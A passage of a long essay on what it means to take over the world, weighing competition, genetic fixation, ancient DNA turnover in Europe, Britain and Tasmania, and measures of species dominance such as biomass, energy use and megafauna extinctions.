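Assadi's main example is farming. A given area of land could feed more farmers than hunters, so farmers tended to win fights over territory, even though early farmers ate worse and had more disease. He doubts that most people would have chosen the change if there had been a way to choose. Many individual bands presumably chose to plant crops, and had good reasons to, but nobody chose a world in which almost everyone had to farm.

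In Assadi's view, any of three things could in principle prevent such a future. A world government could ban practices that are harmful but give an advantage, states could coordinate without one, or defence could become so much easier than attack that communities could ignore their competitors. Suppose we put the chance of no world government at 60%, the chance of no strong coordination in that case at 60%, and the chance of no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others, at 60% too:

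0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.22

If an evolutionary future is certain when all three are missing, its probability is at least 22%. The percentages are invented, and Assadi doesn't defend any particular estimate. He argues that we would have to be very confident about at least one of the three to dismiss the possibility.

Competition doesn't decide everything. Many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, which Assadi considers a competitive disadvantage, and religions and constitutions can last for centuries without obviously helping anyone win wars. He replies that we may be living in an unusual period, because most people are well above subsistence and technology changes too fast for competition to weed out inefficient institutions. Both conditions may end if growth stops. This seems a reasonable worry about the distant future, but it leaves people with a good deal of choice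 now.

Competition has not taken over by the control criterion either, because it isn't an agent. At most, it is what happens when no one is in control. If no one is in control, there is no existing position of power to seize, so it is unclear what a future ruler of the world would be taking, and from whom.

One of Assadi's smaller examples, the fishery at Alanya in Turkey, suggests an answer. In the 1970s, its fishers were in danger of overfishing their waters. They agreed to limit the number of licences, divided the area into numbered spots, drew lots for them and moved along one spot each day, and they enforced the system themselves. Before the agreement, nobody controlled the fishery as a whole. If a company had seized it with gunboats then, the fishers would have lost both their individual access to the water and the chance to reach the agreement, even though they might never have used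 that chance. Similarly, states and individuals each control a small part of the world, and a takeover would deprive them of that control. Nobody has yet controlled the world's overall direction, so the winner would have to create that power, and everyone else would lose the opportunity to create it together.

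## Whether replacing genes or peoples counts

In any finite population, one copy of each gene eventually replaces all the others, even if it is no better than they are. Universal descent from one source is therefore weaker evidence of a takeover than it sounds, even though complete replacement seems like the least arbitrary threshold if we measure takeovers by descendants.

### The odds of reaching everyone

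Humans are *diploid*, meaning that each person carries two copies of most genes, so a population of N people has 2N copies of each such gene. A mutation is *neutral* if it doesn't affect how many children its carrier has. Eventually, every copy of the gene in the population will descend from just one of the present 2N. A new neutral variant in one copy is as likely as any other copy to be that ancestor, so its chance of spreading to the whole population, called *fixation*, is 1/(2N).

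A helpful variant does better but can easily disappear while it is rare. At first only one person carries it, and that person may have no children or may pass on the other copy. Suppose the variant leaves 1 + s copies per generation on average, where s is small, and the actual number varies at random around that average. If p is the chance that its line never dies out, then:

1 − p = e^(−(1 + s)p)

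The left side is the chance that the line dies out. It equals the right side, the chance that every copy in the next generation starts a line that dies out. For small s, the solution is close to p = 2s.

In a population of 10,000, a new neutral variant has a 1 in 20,000 chance of reaching everyone. A variant with a 1% advantage (s = 0.01) has a 1 in 50 chance, which is 400 times as high. But neutral mutations are much more common than helpful ones. If 400 of them arise for every helpful one, as many variants will reach everyone by luck as by advantage.

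The speed of a variant's spread is better evidence of whether it helped its carriers. A neutral variant that reaches everyone in this population takes about 40,000 generations on average, or a million years at 25 years per generation. The helpful one takes about 2,000 generations, or 50,000 years. Geneticists can often detect such a rapid spread because the variant carries long stretches of neighbouring DNA with it before reshuffling breaks them up.

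Some copy has to replace all the others, as one version did in the droplet of bacteria, because the number of original copies with living descendants can fall but never rise. Gravel and Steel (2014), in *The existence and abundance of ghost ancestors in biparental populations*, apply this argument to each site in the genome separately, since parents shuffle their chromosomes before passing them on and neighbouring stretches can come from different ancestors. In one of their simulated populations of 20, one copy took over at every site, but no individual did, because the chromosome that everyone ended up with was a patchwork from eight founders.

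### Mitochondrial Eve

Mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy, have a little DNA, which children inherit only from their mothers. Everyone's mitochondrial DNA goes back to one woman, who lived roughly 150,000 years ago, probably in Africa. Her nickname, "Mitochondrial Eve", is misleading because thousands of other women were alive at the time. Many of them have descendants today, but every line from them to us passes through at least one man. A woman with six sons and no daughters might have had more grandchildren than Eve, but none of them would have carried her mitochondrial DNA.

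Eve need not have had any advantage. In a steady population with 5,000 women, drift alone would produce a common maternal ancestor about 10,000 generations back on average, or 250,000 years. The figure varies so much by chance that 150,000 years is unremarkable.

If the oldest branches of the maternal tree died out tomorrow, the title of Mitochondrial Eve would pass to a woman who lived long after the current one. Her maternal line would have replaced all the others, but it would be strange to say that she had taken over the world tens of thousands of years after her death because other women had no daughters. Even complete replacement therefore has to be compared with what luck alone would produce.

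### The last universal common ancestor

All known cells descend from the *last universal common ancestor*, or LUCA, the organism or population whose descendants split into Bacteria and Archaea, the two oldest branches of life. Moody, Álvarez-Carretero and colleagues (2024), in *The nature of the last universal common ancestor*, estimate that it lived about 4.2 billion years ago, with a range of 4.09 to 4.33 billion. They used genes that had duplicated before LUCA. Both copies went through the same later splits between species, so they could use each fossil date to calibrate the tree twice.

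Moody and colleagues infer from 700 modern genomes that LUCA had about 2,600 proteins, as many as some bacteria have now, so it was much more complex than the first replicator. It also had parts of an immune system, which suggests that viruses were already attacking cells. Moody and colleagues think it very unlikely that LUCA lived alone. If it fed on organic matter, other organisms must have made most of that matter, and if it lived on hydrogen and carbon dioxide, its waste would have fed other organisms.

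The date is less certain than the narrow range suggests. Combining all the analyses gives 3.94 to 4.52 billion years, and the result depends on which events researchers use to limit the age. Some earlier studies gave LUCA a younger age because they assumed that nothing could have survived a heavy asteroid bombardment 3.7 to 3.9 billion years ago. Moody and colleagues reject that limit because the evidence for the bombardment comes from lunar craters and is disputed.

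Biologists also disagree about what LUCA was like. Delaye (2024), in *The Unfinished Reconstructed Nature of the Last Universal Common Ancestor*, finds that different methods identify sets of ancient proteins that only partly overlap. *Introduction to the Special Issue on Early Evolution and the Last Common Ancestor* summarises Patrick Forterre's proposal of a simpler LUCA with an RNA genome. But Forterre also thinks LUCA had contemporaries.

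None of those contemporaries has known cellular descendants. LUCA's descendants may have outcompeted them, or a catastrophe may have spared only one group. Chance could also have eliminated them, since a species, like a gene copy, can't be recovered once it is lost. The replacement may also have been incomplete, because some neighbours could have passed genes to LUCA's descendants before disappearing. *Looking for the Last Universal Common Ancestor (LUCA)* mentions a proposal that LUCA was a single population whose members exchanged genes, in which case life's genes had many sources. LUCA is close to the limit of what standard methods can reconstruct (Goldman and Becerra, 2024, *A New View of the Last Universal Common Ancestor*), so we may never learn whether its neighbours were worse at anything.

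This uncertainty undermines an argument made by a reader of Hanson's *History of Transition Inequality*. The reader wrote that probably only one individual used DNA at first and that all known life now descends from it, so the organisms with RNA genes suffered a genetic takeover. But life would have had some common ancestor whether or not DNA was an improvement, so the case for DNA's advantage has to rest on its chemistry rather than on common descent. And if Forterre is right, the common ancestor of all life had RNA genes. DNA must then have come later, either more than once or by passing between branches, and all life does not descend from a single first user of DNA.

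### Ancestors who left no DNA

Mitochondrial Eve is everyone's ancestor through mothers alone. Universal ancestors through any combination of mothers and fathers are far more recent and numerous. In a well-mixed population of a million, somebody who lived about 20 generations ago, when each family tree has about a million places, will appear in everyone's tree.

In *Modelling the recent common ancestry of all living humans*, Rohde, Olson and Chang (2004) examined whether geography changes this by modelling populations in which people mostly marry within their own group and few migrate. Even in these models, the most recent common ancestor of everyone alive lived only a few thousand years ago. The anthropologist John Hawks writes in *When did humankind's last common ancestor live?* that their most detailed model puts this ancestor about 3,400 years ago, while our last common genetic ancestor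 lived around 200,000 years ago. In *Research on Ancestry*, Olson compares human marriages to a "small world" network, in which a few links between clusters make the whole behave almost like one cluster.

Nobody knows past migration rates well, and one long-isolated people could make the date thousands of years earlier. It would still be far more recent than Eve's.

In the models, everyone who lived a few thousand years before this common ancestor was an ancestor of either everyone alive today or no one alive today. In a simple population with random mating, about 80% of people become ancestors of everyone. If that counted as taking over the world, most of a generation would have done it together.

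Many of these ancestors left us very little DNA, and some left none. We inherit DNA in blocks, and the number of blocks grows much more slowly than the number of lines in the family tree. Suppose there are 36 chromosomes of equal length, as in Gravel and Steel's simulations. Over 10 generations, the set inherited from one parent traces back along 1,024 lines but contains only about 400 blocks. Over 20 generations, there are more than a million lines and about 750 blocks, so nearly all the lines contribute no DNA.

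Gravel and Steel call someone a "super-ghost" if everyone descends from them but nobody has any of their DNA. In their simulated populations of more than a thousand, 1.2% of the founders were super-ghosts after 800 generations. *To what extent does genealogical ancestry imply genetic ancestry?* (2008) shows that the most recent common ancestor of a whole population can be a super-ghost.

Real people also share far fewer genetic ancestors than genealogical ones. *The geography of recent genetic ancestry across Europe* (2012) estimates that someone from Hungary and someone from Britain share about five genetic ancestors who lived 18 to 50 generations ago. For each of these, they share tens of millions of genealogical ancestors, counting a person once for every line of descent. These must include thousands of different people.

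The overlap between peoples that complicates Hanson's count of descendants therefore grows with time. If peoples keep intermarrying, everyone will eventually descend from both the conquerors and the conquered, so both will have the same score. Measuring shares of DNA instead of counting descendants avoids this problem.

### Neanderthals

Geneticists estimate such shares by extracting DNA from skeletons that date from before and after a change. They compare hundreds of thousands of positions in the genome at which people differ and look for the mixture of earlier populations that best matches the later one. The result is a share of ancestry, not the share of people who died.

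Neanderthals disappeared about 40,000 years ago, within several thousand years of the spread of modern humans through Europe. Most people whose ancestors lived outside Africa have about 2% Neanderthal DNA. Different people carry different pieces, which together cover perhaps 40% of the Neanderthal genome. Nobody alive is known to have Neanderthal mitochondrial DNA, which passes from mother to child, or a Neanderthal Y chromosome, which passes from father to son. Neanderthals are extinct if only purely maternal or paternal lines count, even though billions of people descend from them.

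Very different histories could produce the 2% figure. If 200 Neanderthals joined 9,800 modern humans and everyone had equally many children, their descendants would be 2% Neanderthal. The result would be the same if there had been 10,000 Neanderthals and all but 200 of them had died childless. To tell these cases apart, we would need to know how many Neanderthals there were and how much of their DNA natural selection later removed.

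Small amounts of interbreeding can also accumulate as a population spreads. The geneticist David Reich, in an interview that appears in StationLM's *Why the Bronze Age was an inflection point in human evolution*, sketches a model in which modern humans enter from the Middle East and cross a Europe divided into about 100 small areas. He says the model is probably wrong, but its geography is useful for a calculation. Suppose that the advancing group draws just 2% of its members from the local Neanderthals in each area. By the time it has crossed all 100, the original migrants' share of its ancestry is:

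0.98^100 ≈ 0.13

The group would seem to have spread across the continent, but 87% of its ancestry would be Neanderthal. The real figure is much lower, which suggests that interbreeding was rarer than assumed here, that mixed families left fewer descendants, or that later migrants replaced them.

### Farmers and hunters in Europe

Hanson's range for farming, 20–50% ancestry from the invaders, is too low for most of Europe. He published it before anyone had read a whole genome from an ancient human. Olalde, Altena and colleagues (2026), in *Lasting Lower Rhine-Meuse forager ancestry shaped Bell Beaker expansion*, summarise earlier work as showing that 70–100% of local ancestry changed when farmers from Anatolia, in modern Turkey, spread through Europe between 6500 and 4000 BCE. Living Europeans have a smaller share of farmer ancestry, largely because herders from the steppe north of the Black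 Sea arrived later and diluted it, but Hanson's figure was for the population just after the transition.

Olalde and colleagues also describe an exception among 112 people who lived in and around the wetlands of the lower Rhine and Meuse between 8500 and 1700 BCE. Hunter-gatherer ancestry remained at about 40–50% for some 1,500 years after farming began, with the rest coming from farmers. All 43 men from the early and middle farming periods with usable Y chromosomes had male lines typical of hunter-gatherers, but 50 of 71 mitochondrial lines came from farmers. Women from farming communities had apparently joined the hunters, perhaps bringing knowledge of crops and animals. The wetlands still had plenty of fish and game, so people had less reason to depend on farming.

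Even in this region, the farmers' share was at or slightly above the top of Hanson's range. Parts of the Baltic coast fall below it, because people with a lot of farmer ancestry never had a significant impact there. These studies can't test his figures for Africa and Bali.

Hanson's explanation, that the locals learned farming quickly enough to survive, fits the wetlands better than most of Europe. His claim that first movers gained less with each transition can still be true after the correction, since even 100% replacement in Europe would be a smaller gain than a few thousand people becoming the ancestors of everyone. A higher share for the farmers also makes the drop from farming to industry steeper. But copying probably explains less of the decline than he thought.

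A high turnover doesn't show that the farmers killed anyone. Suppose that 1,000 farmers settle among 9,000 hunters without killing or displacing any of them. The hunters' numbers hold steady, while the farmers' grow by 1% a year because their land feeds more people. After 300 years there are nearly 20,000 farmers, or 69% of the combined population. If the two groups then intermarry freely, a geneticist will find a turnover of almost 70%.

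### The Beaker people in Britain

From about 2750 BCE, bell-shaped pots spread across western and central Europe, where they were often buried with archery equipment and copper daggers. Archaeologists had long argued over whether people moved with the pots. Using DNA from 400 ancient Europeans, Olalde, Brace and colleagues (2018) found in *The Beaker phenomenon and the genomic transformation of northwest Europe* that this varied by region. In Iberia, only 8 of the 32 people they analysed from Beaker graves had any steppe ancestry, so the pots had spread there mainly through imitation.

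In Britain, by contrast, Olalde and colleagues estimated that newcomers had replaced at least 90% of local ancestry by 1500–1000 BCE, with a margin of two percentage points. Their sample included 51 people from before Beaker pottery arrived in about 2450 BCE, 37 from Beaker graves and 67 from later periods. The first group had no steppe ancestry, and everyone later had a great deal.

One objection is that the sample favours migrants, because many Britons of the time cremated their dead, which destroys DNA, while the newcomers buried theirs. Armit and Reich (2021), in *The return of the Beaker Folk?*, accept that locals may have survived for centuries without appearing in the DNA samples. But if there had been many of them, their ancestry should have become much more common again as the groups mixed, and it increased only modestly. This is convincing evidence that the change was large, but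 it doesn't show how quickly it happened.

Newer work has raised the estimate slightly. Olalde and colleagues (2026) used the unusual hunter-gatherer ancestry of the Rhine–Meuse wetlands as a marker and found it in 28 people from Beaker graves in Britain, whose mixture matched that of Beaker users across the North Sea. So even their ancestry from earlier farmers could have been continental. By the Early Bronze Age, the old British population accounted for at most 8% of ancestry and possibly none. *Diachronic reuse of Neolithic burial monuments by Bronze Age newcomers* finds the same turnover in 30 people from twelve burial sites in south-west England. At three of the sites, the newcomers had put their dead in the earlier population's tombs.

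Which lineage seems to have won can depend on which part of the genome is examined. *Ancient DNA at the edge of the world* reports substantial replacement across the genome in Orkney, but the local male lines persisted.

| Case | Newcomers' share of the whole genome | Male lines afterwards | Female lines afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern humans and Neanderthals, outside Africa | About 98% | All from newcomers | All from newcomers |
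| Farmers in the Rhine–Meuse wetlands | 50–60% | All 43 local | 50 of 71 from newcomers |
| Beaker users in Britain | 90–100% | More than 90% from newcomers | Many new lines |
| Bronze Age Orkney | Most | Local lines persisted | Very different from before |

If the islanders of Orkney passed land from father to son, they might have seen generations of wives arriving from elsewhere rather than a takeover. The whole genome is a better guide to displacement than a single line of descent because it samples thousands of ancestors, but it doesn't show who owned the land or whose customs prevailed.

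### Chance, absorption and violence

Armit and Reich estimate that newcomers replaced 93% of Britain's gene pool, but they find little sign of large-scale violence. Archaeologists have found no mass graves or rise in injuries from these centuries, although they have found many violent deaths from earlier in the Neolithic. Evidence of crops is also scarce between about 2900 and 2450 BCE, so the population may already have been small and scattered. New diseases could have reduced it further. Much of the land may have been nearly empty when the newcomers' descendants filled it.

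Rising seas cut Tasmania off from Australia about 12,000 years ago, and there is no evidence that anyone crossed until European ships came. After British colonists arrived in 1803, as Hawks recounts, disease killed many Aboriginal people, and colonists and sailors murdered many others. The government forced survivors into camps and paid bounties for their capture. Within a century, all their remaining descendants also had British or other ancestors. The Aboriginal Tasmanians survived genealogically, but their share of the island's DNA became very small, as the earlier Britons' share had in Britain, though much more of the loss in Tasmania was deliberate.

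Chance, absorption and violence should not count alike, and they are different kinds of things. Chance is a reason one line spread, absorption is something that can happen to the other population, and violence is a means of replacing it. They can occur together, as when colonists kill most of a people and have children with the survivors. Interbreeding is not evidence of peace, since enslavement and rape have also mixed populations.

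Spread by chance alone shouldn't count as a takeover. Drift would have made some woman the ancestor of everyone's mitochondrial DNA, so Mitochondrial Eve and her descendants need not have had any advantage. The same applies to LUCA unless there is independent evidence that its descendants outcompeted their neighbours.

Absorption is harder to judge from shares of ancestry. Suppose 900 settlers land on each of two islands. The first has 100 inhabitants, who marry the settlers and have as many children as they would have had anyway. The second has 1,000, and the settlers kill 900 of them and marry the rest. The next generation has 90% settler ancestry on both islands, but only the 900 people killed on the second have lost descendants they would otherwise have had.

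A better measure of displacement would compare how many descendants the earlier inhabitants left with how many they would have left if the newcomers had never come. On this measure, the first island has had no displacement and the second has had a great deal. Tasmania clearly resembles the second. The newcomers' share of ancestry is above 90% for both Britain and the Neanderthals, but we don't know the original numbers well enough to say how closely either case resembles either island.

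The measure deliberately excludes intention, so a people killed by an unfamiliar disease counts as displaced just as much as a people killed by an army. Distinguishing these cases requires the control criterion or a moral judgement about what the newcomers did. Armit and Reich ask whether the migrants to Britain were "conscious of their part in a cultural (and genetic) takeover". Even if they were, thousands of families who each wanted a farm would not have been an agent in control of Britain. The colonial government in Tasmania was much closer to being such an agent, because it could order the removal of the people who already lived there.

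## Whether a dominant species has taken over the world

Shares of ancestry can't show whether one species has taken over from another, since most species don't interbreed. Writers who call a group of organisms dominant use other measures, such as its population, total mass, energy use, geographic range, how much it has changed its surroundings or how many other species it has wiped out.

### Six measures and their winners

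Viruses are the most numerous biological entities, and bacteria are the most numerous cellular organisms. Nematodes, a group of mostly microscopic worms, are the most numerous animals, but *The biomass distribution on Earth* (Bar-On, Phillips and Milo, 2018) estimates that they make up only about 1% of the mass of animal life.

The census by Bar-On and colleagues measures *biomass* by the carbon in living things, which avoids differences in water content. The total is about 550 billion tonnes. Plants account for 450 billion, bacteria for 70 billion and all animals for 2 billion. Humans, at 0.06 billion, are about 0.01% of the total. The figure for bacteria could be wrong by a factor of ten, because about 90% of their mass is deep underground, where researchers have taken few samples. Bar-On and colleagues still estimate a roughly 90% chance that plants are the heaviest kingdom.

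The ranking depends on how broadly we define the groups being compared. One species of Antarctic krill weighs about as much as all the world's termites, which include thousands of species. Humans weigh very little compared with all plants, but few other animal species weigh as much in total.

Mass is also a poor guide to activity. About 70% of plant biomass is stems and trunks, mostly wood with little metabolic activity. Life on land outweighs life in the sea by almost 80 to 1, yet plants on land and algae in the sea produce roughly equal amounts of new growth each year. Marine algae produce this much because new ones replace the old within days.

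The palaeontologist Geerat Vermeij prefers to measure *power*, the energy an organism takes up or spends per unit of time. In Big Biology's *How power explains the history of life*, an interview about his 2023 book, he argues that most natural selection comes from an organism's enemies, including competitors, predators and diseases. Organisms that can spend energy faster tend to do better against these enemies. Flight, deep roots and the merger of two cells that led to complex life all increased organisms' power. He considers power in the sense of influence an expression of this physical power.

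Energy is a better measure of takeover than mass, because energy captured by one organism is no longer available to its rivals. But Vermeij also counts a group's numbers, its rate of reproduction and the productivity of whole ecosystems as dimensions of power. When the interviewers asked about viruses, he answered that they are powerful in huge numbers. With so many dimensions, almost any successful group could count as having taken over the world.

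The result also depends on whether we count power per individual or in total. A human body uses about 100 watts. If we include fuel and electricity, the average person uses about 2,400 watts, more than the body of a resting elephant. Humanity as a whole uses about 20 trillion watts, about a quarter of the roughly 80 trillion watts that land plants store in new growth.

Stephen Jay Gould, also a palaeontologist, argued in *Full House* (1996) that every age has been an age of bacteria. He thought the ages of fishes, reptiles and mammals in older textbooks were named after only a few unusually complex animals. Life began close to the lowest possible complexity, so it could spread only towards greater complexity. The most complex organisms became more complex over time, but the most common organisms were still bacteria. Gould cited the numbers of bacteria, their range of habitats and chemical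 abilities, and the dependence of other life on them. He also suggested that bacteria might outweigh all other life, which the later census makes unlikely.

| Measure | Leading group | Where humans stand |
|---|---|---|
| Number | Viruses, or bacteria among cells | About 8 billion, fewer than chickens |
| Biomass | Plants | 0.01% of the total |
| Energy use | Plants and algae | A quarter of what land plants store, counting fuel and electricity |
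| Geographic range | Bacteria and archaea, including in rock deep underground | Every continent, but little of the sea |
| Effect on surroundings | Cyanobacteria | Large but recent |
| Extinctions caused | Uncertain | More than any other living species, as far as anyone knows |

Gould makes a good case that bacteria are dominant, but a species can be dominant without having taken over. If bacteria have been the most common form of life almost from the start, they had very little to take over from.

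### Cyanobacteria and the rise of oxygen

Cyanobacteria transformed a world that other organisms already occupied. Earlier photosynthetic bacteria probably got electrons from substances such as hydrogen sulphide and dissolved iron, which were plentiful only in some places. Cyanobacteria evolved a way to use sunlight to split water, which was available almost everywhere. They used electrons from the water to turn carbon dioxide into sugar, and released oxygen as waste.

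The ancestors of today's cyanobacteria probably emerged 3.2 to 2.8 billion years ago, according to *Early‐Branching Cyanobacteria Grow Faster and Upregulate Superoxide Dismutase Activity*, although other estimates exist. Oxygen began to build up in the air only about 2.45 billion years ago, probably because iron and volcanic gases had reacted with most of it until then. The group's early history is poorly known because few rocks and recognisable fossils survive from this period, as Schirrmeister, Gugger and Donoghue (2015) explain in *Cyanobacteria and the Great Oxidation Event*.

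The evidence for the oxygen itself is much better. *The Great Oxygenation Event as a consequence of ecological dynamics* lists several independent signs. For example, grains of uraninite, a mineral that breaks down in the presence of oxygen, disappear from river sandstones, while rust-coloured sediments appear on land. Sulphur in older rocks indicates that the air had held at most about a hundred-thousandth of today's oxygen. The level then rose to between 1% and 5% of today's, at least a thousandfold increase, but it didn't approach modern values until 500 to 600 million years ago.

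Garcia-Pichel, Lombard and colleagues (2019) point out in *Timing the Evolutionary Advent of Cyanobacteria and the Later Great Oxidation Event* that oxygen is poisonous to all life because it damages unprotected cells. Organisms that evolved defences could use it to burn their food. This gives a cell about fifteen times as much usable energy from sugar as fermentation does, and nearly all animals depend on that extra energy.

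It is less clear how many species oxygen killed. *The strange history of atmospheric oxygen* calls the resulting extinction one of the most disastrous biological events in Earth's history, but it also says oxygen rose to about its present pressure at that time, far above the other estimates. *Theory and classification of mass extinction causation* more cautiously describes the evidence of mass extinction among microbes as scant, but considers mass mortality a reasonable inference from oxygen's toxicity. This seems right, because microbes leave few fossils that anyone can assign to a species, and thousands of species could have died out without leaving any.

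Many organisms that couldn't tolerate oxygen survived where it didn't reach. *Microbial Diversity and Sulfur Cycling in an Early Earth Analogue* compares communities at a modern site that resembles the early Earth, and finds far more diversity in the oxygen-free part than in the water exposed to oxygen. According to the study, this difference suggests how far oxygen has restricted ancient lineages. It also suggests that many of those lineages are still alive, as they are in seabed mud and animal guts.

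Cyanobacteria probably changed the planet's surface more than any other group of organisms, yet they don't clearly meet any of the four criteria for a takeover. They fail the control criterion because they had no collective plan. They still inherit DNA, so they didn't introduce a new hereditary material. Nobody knows how many lineages they displaced. Later life depended on the oxygen they released, but it also depended on the boulder that sheltered the first replicator. Cyanobacteria also didn't steer the atmosphere towards a state that suited them. Early-branching cyanobacteria grow faster under a simulated oxygen-free atmosphere like the one their ancestors destroyed.

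Cyanobacteria's best claim to having taken over the world is through their descendants. Chloroplasts, which carry out photosynthesis in plant cells, descend from cyanobacteria that an ancestor of plants engulfed. Most of the original genes have since disappeared or moved into the plant's chromosomes. Someone who counts chloroplasts as cyanobacteria could say that cyanobacteria supply the energy for plants, the kingdom with the most biomass, though only as parts of other organisms.

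### Driving rivals out or filling empty space

When one group of animals becomes rare in the fossil record while another becomes common, the newcomers may have driven the old group out, or something else may have killed it and left room for them. Palaeontologists distinguish these cases by checking whether the two groups lived in the same places and needed the same resources, and whether the newcomers became common before the old group declined. They also check whether the old group lost species faster, or produced new ones more slowly, when the newcomers were abundant. If the old group collapsed together with many unrelated groups and the newcomers spread only afterwards, the newcomers probably took the room it had left.

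The timing is often hard to establish. Hatfield, Allen and colleagues note in *The greatest extinction event in 66 million years* that reliable dating for the distant past is often no finer than hundreds of thousands of years. If one species eliminated another in ten thousand years, the rise of the first and the disappearance of the second would appear to happen at once.

Brachiopods are shellfish that look like clams but aren't closely related to them. They were once common on the seabed, but clams and other bivalves are far more common now. The main change came at the end-Permian extinction, 252 million years ago, which hit brachiopods much harder. Both groups filter food from seawater, so biologists long supposed that clams had slowly outcompeted brachiopods. In 1980, Gould and C. Bradford Calloway found that the two groups' diversity hadn't moved in opposite directions, as it should have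 if one was steadily replacing the other.

That doesn't rule out competition. In 2015, Lee Hsiang Liow and colleagues found that new kinds of brachiopod appeared faster when bivalves were going extinct faster, which suggests that bivalves had been holding them back. A catastrophe can remove most of a group, and competition can then prevent its recovery.

Alexis Rojas and colleagues built a network model of 500 million years of marine fossils and, according to the Florida Museum, found a gradual transition between about 250 and 66 million years ago, in addition to the abrupt ones at mass extinctions. During this period, bony fish, crustaceans and predatory snails became more common, and their prey evolved thicker shells, moved faster or hid beneath the seabed. This is better evidence of active displacement, though the newcomers mostly ate the older animals rather than competing with them for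 food.

Mammals replaced the large dinosaurs but did not drive them out. The two groups lived alongside each other for well over 100 million years, and mammals mostly stayed small. Then an asteroid struck 66 million years ago, and about 76% of species died out, including every dinosaur except birds. *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions* (Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues, 2024) shows that the size of the largest mammals then increased steadily. If either group had been suppressing the other, it was probably the dinosaurs suppressing the mammals, because mammals grew large only after the large dinosaurs were gone.

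Even the mammals' later success depends on how it is measured. Birds, which are living dinosaurs, have about 11,000 species and mammals about 6,500, but all wild mammals together weigh over three times as much as all wild birds.

The asteroid also shows that a count of extinctions can't identify a takeover by itself. It eliminated more species than humans have, but no lineage or agent caused the impact. Extinctions are relevant when a group causes them and gains more of the world as a result.

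### How much humans have taken

Humans have gained much at the expense of other mammals. Greenspoon and colleagues (2023), in *The global biomass of wild mammals*, estimate that humans weigh about 390 million tonnes, livestock 630 million and wild marine mammals 40 million. The Weizmann Institute of Science, whose researchers led the census, puts wild land mammals at only about 20 million. These are live weights, so they exceed the carbon figures above. Humans make up about 36% of total mammal weight and wild mammals about 5%.

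Critics of the census proposed a method that puts the combined mass of 158 species of wild land mammals at 55 million tonnes. Greenspoon, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) argue in *Reply to Santini et al* that this method implies unreasonably high populations. Even if the critics were right, livestock would still outweigh wild land mammals by more than ten to one.

The historical comparison is less certain. Bar-On and colleagues estimate that the total mass of mammals has roughly quadrupled since before the losses of large animals, because people and livestock have added far more mass than wild mammals have lost. *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies* questions the starting figure, since wild herbivores may once have been much more abundant than this figure implies. If so, more of the livestock mass replaced that of wild animals instead of adding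 to the total.

Humans have reduced plant biomass by about half since civilisation began, a loss of some 450 billion tonnes of carbon. That is about 2,800 times the carbon in all the people and livestock now alive, which is about 0.16 billion tonnes.

The share of plant growth that humans take is a closer approximation to Vermeij's power. Matej, Weidinger and colleagues (2025), in *A global land-use data cube 1992–2020*, start with the amount that would grow on land each year if nobody used it. They then add up what people harvest or destroy during harvest, and what no longer grows because people have changed the land. In billions of tonnes of carbon for 2020, the result is:

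(10.3 + 1.4) / 62.3 ≈ 19%

The share is 36% in Europe and 14% in North America. Since the sea produces about as much plant growth as the land, the share for the whole planet would be closer to 10%. The measure can also understate the impact of intensive farming. Fertiliser and irrigation help the world's cropland as a whole grow more than wild vegetation would, and the calculation subtracts this extra growth from the human share.

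Estimates of land use vary even more with the definition. In Matej and colleagues' data, buildings and roads cover about 1% of the land, cropland 12%, forestry 15% and grazing 36%, for a total of about 64%. But the grazing category includes open woodland and whatever land was left after they mapped everything else. A herder may cross some of it only once a year, which is a much weaker form of possession than growing wheat on it.

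A newer measure multiplies the mass of animals by the distance they travel. Milo and colleagues (2025), in *Human biomass movement exceeds the biomass movement of all land animals combined*, find that human movement is about 40 times that of all wild birds, land mammals and land arthropods, such as insects, combined. Human walking alone is six times the movement of these animals. Marine animals still move more than humans do, even though fishing and whaling have halved their movement since 1850.

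### Who killed the largest animals

Humans may have begun displacing other large animals long before farming. Of 57 species of plant-eating land mammals that weighed a tonne or more, only 11 survived the last 50,000 years or so. Svenning and colleagues argue that humans were the main cause. The losses roughly followed the spread of people, occurring mostly 60,000 to 40,000 years ago in Australia, after about 20,000 years ago in the Americas and only about 600 years ago in New Zealand. They affected large animals far more than small ones, in tropical forests as well as on cold plains. Relatives of elephants had lived in Europe for 18 million years and in North America for 16 million, through earlier ice ages that were at least as severe.

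*Climate change, not human population growth, correlates with Late Quaternary megafauna declines* (Stewart, Carleton and Groucutt, 2021) reached the opposite conclusion for North America. The study used the number of radiocarbon-dated remains as a rough guide to past populations of people and animals, allowing for uncertainty in each date. Between 15,000 and 11,700 years ago, large animals became scarcer when the climate cooled, but their numbers showed no relation to human numbers. *Population reconstructions for humans and megafauna suggest mixed causes* (Broughton and Weitzel, 2018) had used the same data with a simpler method and linked three cases to hunting and five to climate. Critics doubted that accurate guides to population exist for this period, and Stewart and colleagues (2022) defended their result.

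The method may also miss the kind of hunting that matters most. Large animals breed slowly, so even light hunting can exceed their population growth. Suppose a species' births exceed its natural deaths by 3% a year and hunters kill 4%. The population shrinks by about 1% a year, so 100,000 animals become fewer than ten within a thousand years, without any rise in human numbers for the method to detect.

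Other evidence weakens the simplest version of the hunting hypothesis. Sites where people clearly killed these animals are rare. *Australia's First Peoples* re-examines a cut bone once taken as evidence of butchery and concludes that someone probably cut it after it had dried or fossilised. *Patterns of late Holocene and historical extinctions on Madagascar* finds that hunters had reached the island over 4,000 years ago, but large animals in its wetter regions collapsed only about 1,000 years ago. This is evidence against rapid overhunting by the first arrivals, though later human activities could still have caused the collapse.

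Humans were probably the main cause of the extinctions worldwide, though the mixture of hunting, habitat change and climate must have varied. A correlation with cooling on one continent can't explain why so many species that had survived earlier ice ages disappeared at different times around the world. In *Worldwide Late Pleistocene and Early Holocene population declines in extant megafauna*, Bergman, Pedersen and colleagues (2023) report that the genomes of surviving large mammals also show population declines, which fit the spread of humans better than changes in climate.

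The total losses are still far below those caused by the asteroid. Hatfield and colleagues estimate that about 11% of mammal genera and 12% of bird species have disappeared in the last 130,000 years. They think this probably exceeds most other extinction events since the dinosaurs died out, with the possible exception of one 34 million years ago. But the comparison is difficult because many recent losses were on islands, where fossils rarely form, so similar losses in the distant past could have left no record.

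### A species that never acts as one

A species can displace others without acting as a single agent, because displacement doesn't depend on intention. Nobody directed most of the displacement humans have caused. The Polynesian settlers who hunted the moa, a giant flightless bird of New Zealand, to extinction presumably just wanted food.

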